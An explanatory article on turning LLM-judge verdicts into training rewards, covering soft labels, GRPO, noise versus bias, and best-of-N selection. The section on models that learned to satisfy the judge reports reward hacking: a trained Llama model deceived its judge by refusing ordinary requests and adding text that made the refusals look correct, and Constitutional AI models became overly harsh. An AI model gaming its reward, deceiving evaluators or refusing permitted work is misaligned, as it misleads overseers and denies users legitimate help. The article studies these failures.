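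For numerical scores, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a labeled sample to the judge's overall average. This assumes that the average difference is the same in the sample as in the full test. Both corrections adjust the overall result but not the individual verdicts. They also apply only to the exact procedure that produced the labeled sample's verdicts, so an evaluator who changes the prompt or the number of votes has to estimate the errors again.

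## What happens when averaged scores are used to train a model?

Averaging makes a judge's rewards less noisy, which can make training faster and steadier. But the model still learns whatever the judge consistently prefers. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of updates even without averaging, while a bias pushes every update in the same direction. Averaging also breaks ties between answers and reduces the risk of picking an answer that scored high by chance.

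### From a judgment to a training signal

A judge's output can reach the model by two routes, either through a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts or directly as a reward. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the difference between the two numbers sets the predicted probability q that A is better:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores for answers A and B to reduce the loss −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the label and q is the model's predicted probability that A is better. A hard label is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if it chose B. A soft label is the judge's probability for A, such as 0.7. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so a label of 0.7 trains the model to score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hard label of 1 keeps pushing the two scores further apart.

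For direct rewards, a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If all four score 7, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

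The three methods for steadying a judge fit into these routes as follows:

| Method | Label for a reward model | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probabilities | Soft label, such as 0.7 for A | Expected score |
| Order swapping | Average of the labels from both orders | Only for rewards based on comparisons |
| Repeated sampling | Share of samples that chose A | Mean of several scores |

### Two early systems

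Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) used the judge's probabilities for its two options as soft labels. These worked much better than hard labels, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

Bai and colleagues found that when the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. They limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60% instead of averaging over several chains of thought per pair. This range worked better than 20% to 80%. Without any limits, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

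A limit of 60% turns a label of 98% into 60%, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.4 instead of 3.9. But the limit also discards information. If the sampled chain of thought favors A, a pair on which every chain would favor A gets the same label as a pair on which only 60% would. Averaging several chains would distinguish the two pairs.

Bai and colleagues also picked one of 16 written principles at random for each pair, which made the preference model more robust. This averages over different wordings across the dataset without extra calls.

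In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 models to compare pairs of summaries and chat responses. The judge wrote a rationale, and the researchers then read its probabilities for "1" and "2". They did this with each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities into a soft label. The largest model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of summary pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

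Another experiment in the same paper averaged the judge's probabilities across several sampled rationales, a method called self-consistency. With one rationale and greedy decoding, the judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs. With 16 rationales, agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0.

This result is weak evidence about averaging, because the temperature changed too. Using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, so the loss probably came from worse rationales at higher temperatures, as Lee and colleagues suggest. They report no single-sample result at those temperatures, so averaging may still have beaten a single rationale sampled at the same temperature. The test also included only pairs on which the human raters were highly confident, so there were few close calls for averaging to settle.

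Small differences in label quality may affect the trained model's quality. Lee and colleagues trained one model on labels that matched human preferences 76.1% of the time and another on labels that matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the second model's summaries in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after an adjustment for length. However, this result comes from only one pair of training runs.

### Why noise cancels and bias does not

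Suppose a model answers each prompt either plainly or with padding, and starts by padding half its answers. Padding makes an answer 0.2 points worse, and the judge's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1. On each of 1,000 prompts, the judge scores one answer of each kind, and training changes the log-odds of padding by a hundredth of the difference between the scores. The table compares an unbiased judge with one that adds 0.5 points for length. The ranges cover one standard deviation either side.

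| Judge | Scores per answer | Prompts on which padding scores higher | Share of padded answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 44% | 12% (8–17%) |
| Unbiased | 8 | 34% | 12% (10–14%) |
| Favors length | 1 | 58% | 95% (93–97%) |
| Favors length | 8 | 73% | 95% (94–96%) |

A model trained with the unbiased judge learns to avoid padding, even though that judge scores the worse answer higher on 44% of prompts. A model trained with the biased judge learns to pad almost every answer, and averaging eight scores only makes that outcome more predictable.

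*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise can still reverse an answer's advantage, so that training discourages a good answer. If the noise is as large as the real spread among eight answers, an answer one standard deviation above the group's average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. Averaging four scores per answer cuts this to about 2%.

Averaging doesn't help when all the answers are equally good. Their scores then differ only by noise, and GRPO divides these differences by the scores' standard deviation, which makes them look as large as real differences in quality. Averaging shrinks the differences and the standard deviation together, so the advantages stay the same size. The resulting updates point in random directions and mainly waste training effort.

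### Current practice

*Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model for legal and other professional work, describes how its developers measure judge noise before training. They score the same answers several times and compute a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = σ(answers) / σ(judge)

Here σ(answers) is the standard deviation of the expected scores of different answers to one prompt, and σ(judge) is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one answer. The developers found that this ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and they use it to reject noisy judge prompts and settings. During training, the judge scores each answer only once.

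A judge that consistently favors long answers can also have a high ratio, so the developers check separately whether the scores match experts' preferences.

Scoring each answer once can be the best use of a budget. Let V be the variance that an answer adds to an update for reasons other than judge noise, and σ² the noise variance of one score. If generating an answer costs g and judging it once costs c, the most precise update for a given budget uses about

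k = √((σ²/V) × (g/c))

scores per answer. When σ² equals V and an answer costs four times as much to generate as to judge, the best number is two. If generating and judging cost the same, it is one, and the remaining money is better spent on more answers.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the judge's expected score as the reward so that rewards would be more discriminating. They found that a reasoning judge can use at least as much computation as the model being trained, and they gave each the same number of GPUs.

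None of these studies trained the same model once on single scores and once on averages of several, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

### Models that learned to satisfy the judge

When a model exploits loopholes in its reward instead of improving, this is usually called reward hacking (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). In Constitutional AI, models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

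The experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues come closest to testing whether removing noise prevents reward hacking. They trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train three other models. Some judges gave scores without reasoning first, so their expected scores contained practically no sampling noise. All the models trained with these judges still ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. Larger judges delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, didn't prevent it either.

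Models trained with reasoning judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but one of them, a Llama 3.1 8B model, did so by deceiving that judge. In about 100 outputs that the researchers read, the model consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that made the refusals look correct. This small model scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, more than Gemini 2.5. In a further test, each answer's reward was its average win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. The model again learned to mislead the judge, even though each reward combined several verdicts.

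Swapping the order of the answers doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the judge either. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT score pairs of answers in both orders and averaged the scores. The judge still tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones. Its preferences matched human labels on 78% of open questions, but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions.

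After training on these labels, the model won more human preference comparisons, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. When the researchers gave the judge the correct answers to the math and multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on both rose to at least 80%. Training on the new labels and some extra safety data raised the satisfaction rate to 2.08 points above the untrained model's. The test had only 240 prompts, so the two changes amount to about 11 and 5 answers.

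Evidence that AI feedback makes answers longer is weaker. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, summaries grew from an average of 132 characters to 164 after training on AI feedback, but also to 161 after training on human feedback, so a bias peculiar to LLM judges can't explain most of the growth. People preferred the AI-feedback summaries to the original model's in 71% of comparisons, but in only 59% after an adjustment for length.

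### Fewer ties and finer rewards

GRPO can't learn from a judge's scores when every answer in a group gets the same one. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that such scores add nothing to the ranking of the answers. Rounding causes some of these ties, and *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) argues that rounding matters most when the score is an optimization target.

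A finer scale can improve training even if the judge becomes less accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared rewards based on yes-or-no verdicts with rewards based on ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight settings and led to better average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led to better scores in 7 of 8 comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less often than its yes-or-no verdicts did.

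Many of the differences were small. One of the largest was a rise from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions. Ratings were also more repeatable in most settings, so the improvement may not come only from fewer ties.

Averaged and expected scores are also finer-grained than single scores. In *IRPM* (2026), a judge gave tied scores on 8.2% of pairs on average, and averaging eight scores removed many of these ties. Since a tie counted as half correct, breaking ties could have raised accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points.

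*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used expected scores to label its preference data after comparing them with the most likely score. On RewardBench 2, the judge averaged 0.744 with expected scores and 0.698 with the most likely score. On another benchmark, expected scores raised the judge's agreement with people from 60.4% to 62.7% but slightly lowered the rank correlation, from 0.70 to 0.67.

Finer scores aren't always an advantage. If all the answers in a group are equally good, GRPO makes no update when their scores tie, but when averaging leaves tiny random differences between the scores, GRPO updates the model based on that noise.

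### Lucky scores

Developers often generate many answers and keep only the highest-scoring one, to show to a user or to train on. This is called best-of-N selection. Ties can make the choice arbitrary. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and the best of four answers tied with at least one other 99% of the time.

Without ties, the winner may owe its position partly to luck. Suppose a judge scores eight answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, with noise of the same size. On average, the winner leads the group's mean by these amounts:

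| Scores per answer | Measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With one score per answer, half of the highest-scoring answer's apparent lead is luck. Averaging four scores per answer makes the winner's real lead about a quarter larger. Scoring the winner again gives a fair estimate of its quality, because the new score was not used to select it.

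For the same number of judge calls, scoring more answers can work better than scoring each answer more times. With 32 calls, scoring 32 answers once each gives a real lead of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.3 for scoring eight answers four times each. If the noise were twice as large, scoring eight answers four times each would be slightly better (1.0 compared with 0.9). These figures don't include the compute needed to generate the extra answers.

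Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair favors answers that scored high or low partly by luck. *Thomson* describes building some of its preference pairs this way and dropping pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.10, because the judge's variability makes them ambiguous.

Selecting answers by their judge scores does find better ones in practice. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised them by 17.2. A separate model graded the chosen answers, so lucky scores from the first judge didn't inflate these gains, though biases shared by the two models could have.

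Averaging also makes selection more sensitive to bias. Suppose the judge in the example is biased toward a certain style, unrelated to quality, and this shifts its scores by a standard deviation of 1 point. With one score per answer, the winner leads by 0.8 points in quality and gets another 0.8 points for its style. With 16 scores per answer, both figures rise to 1.0.
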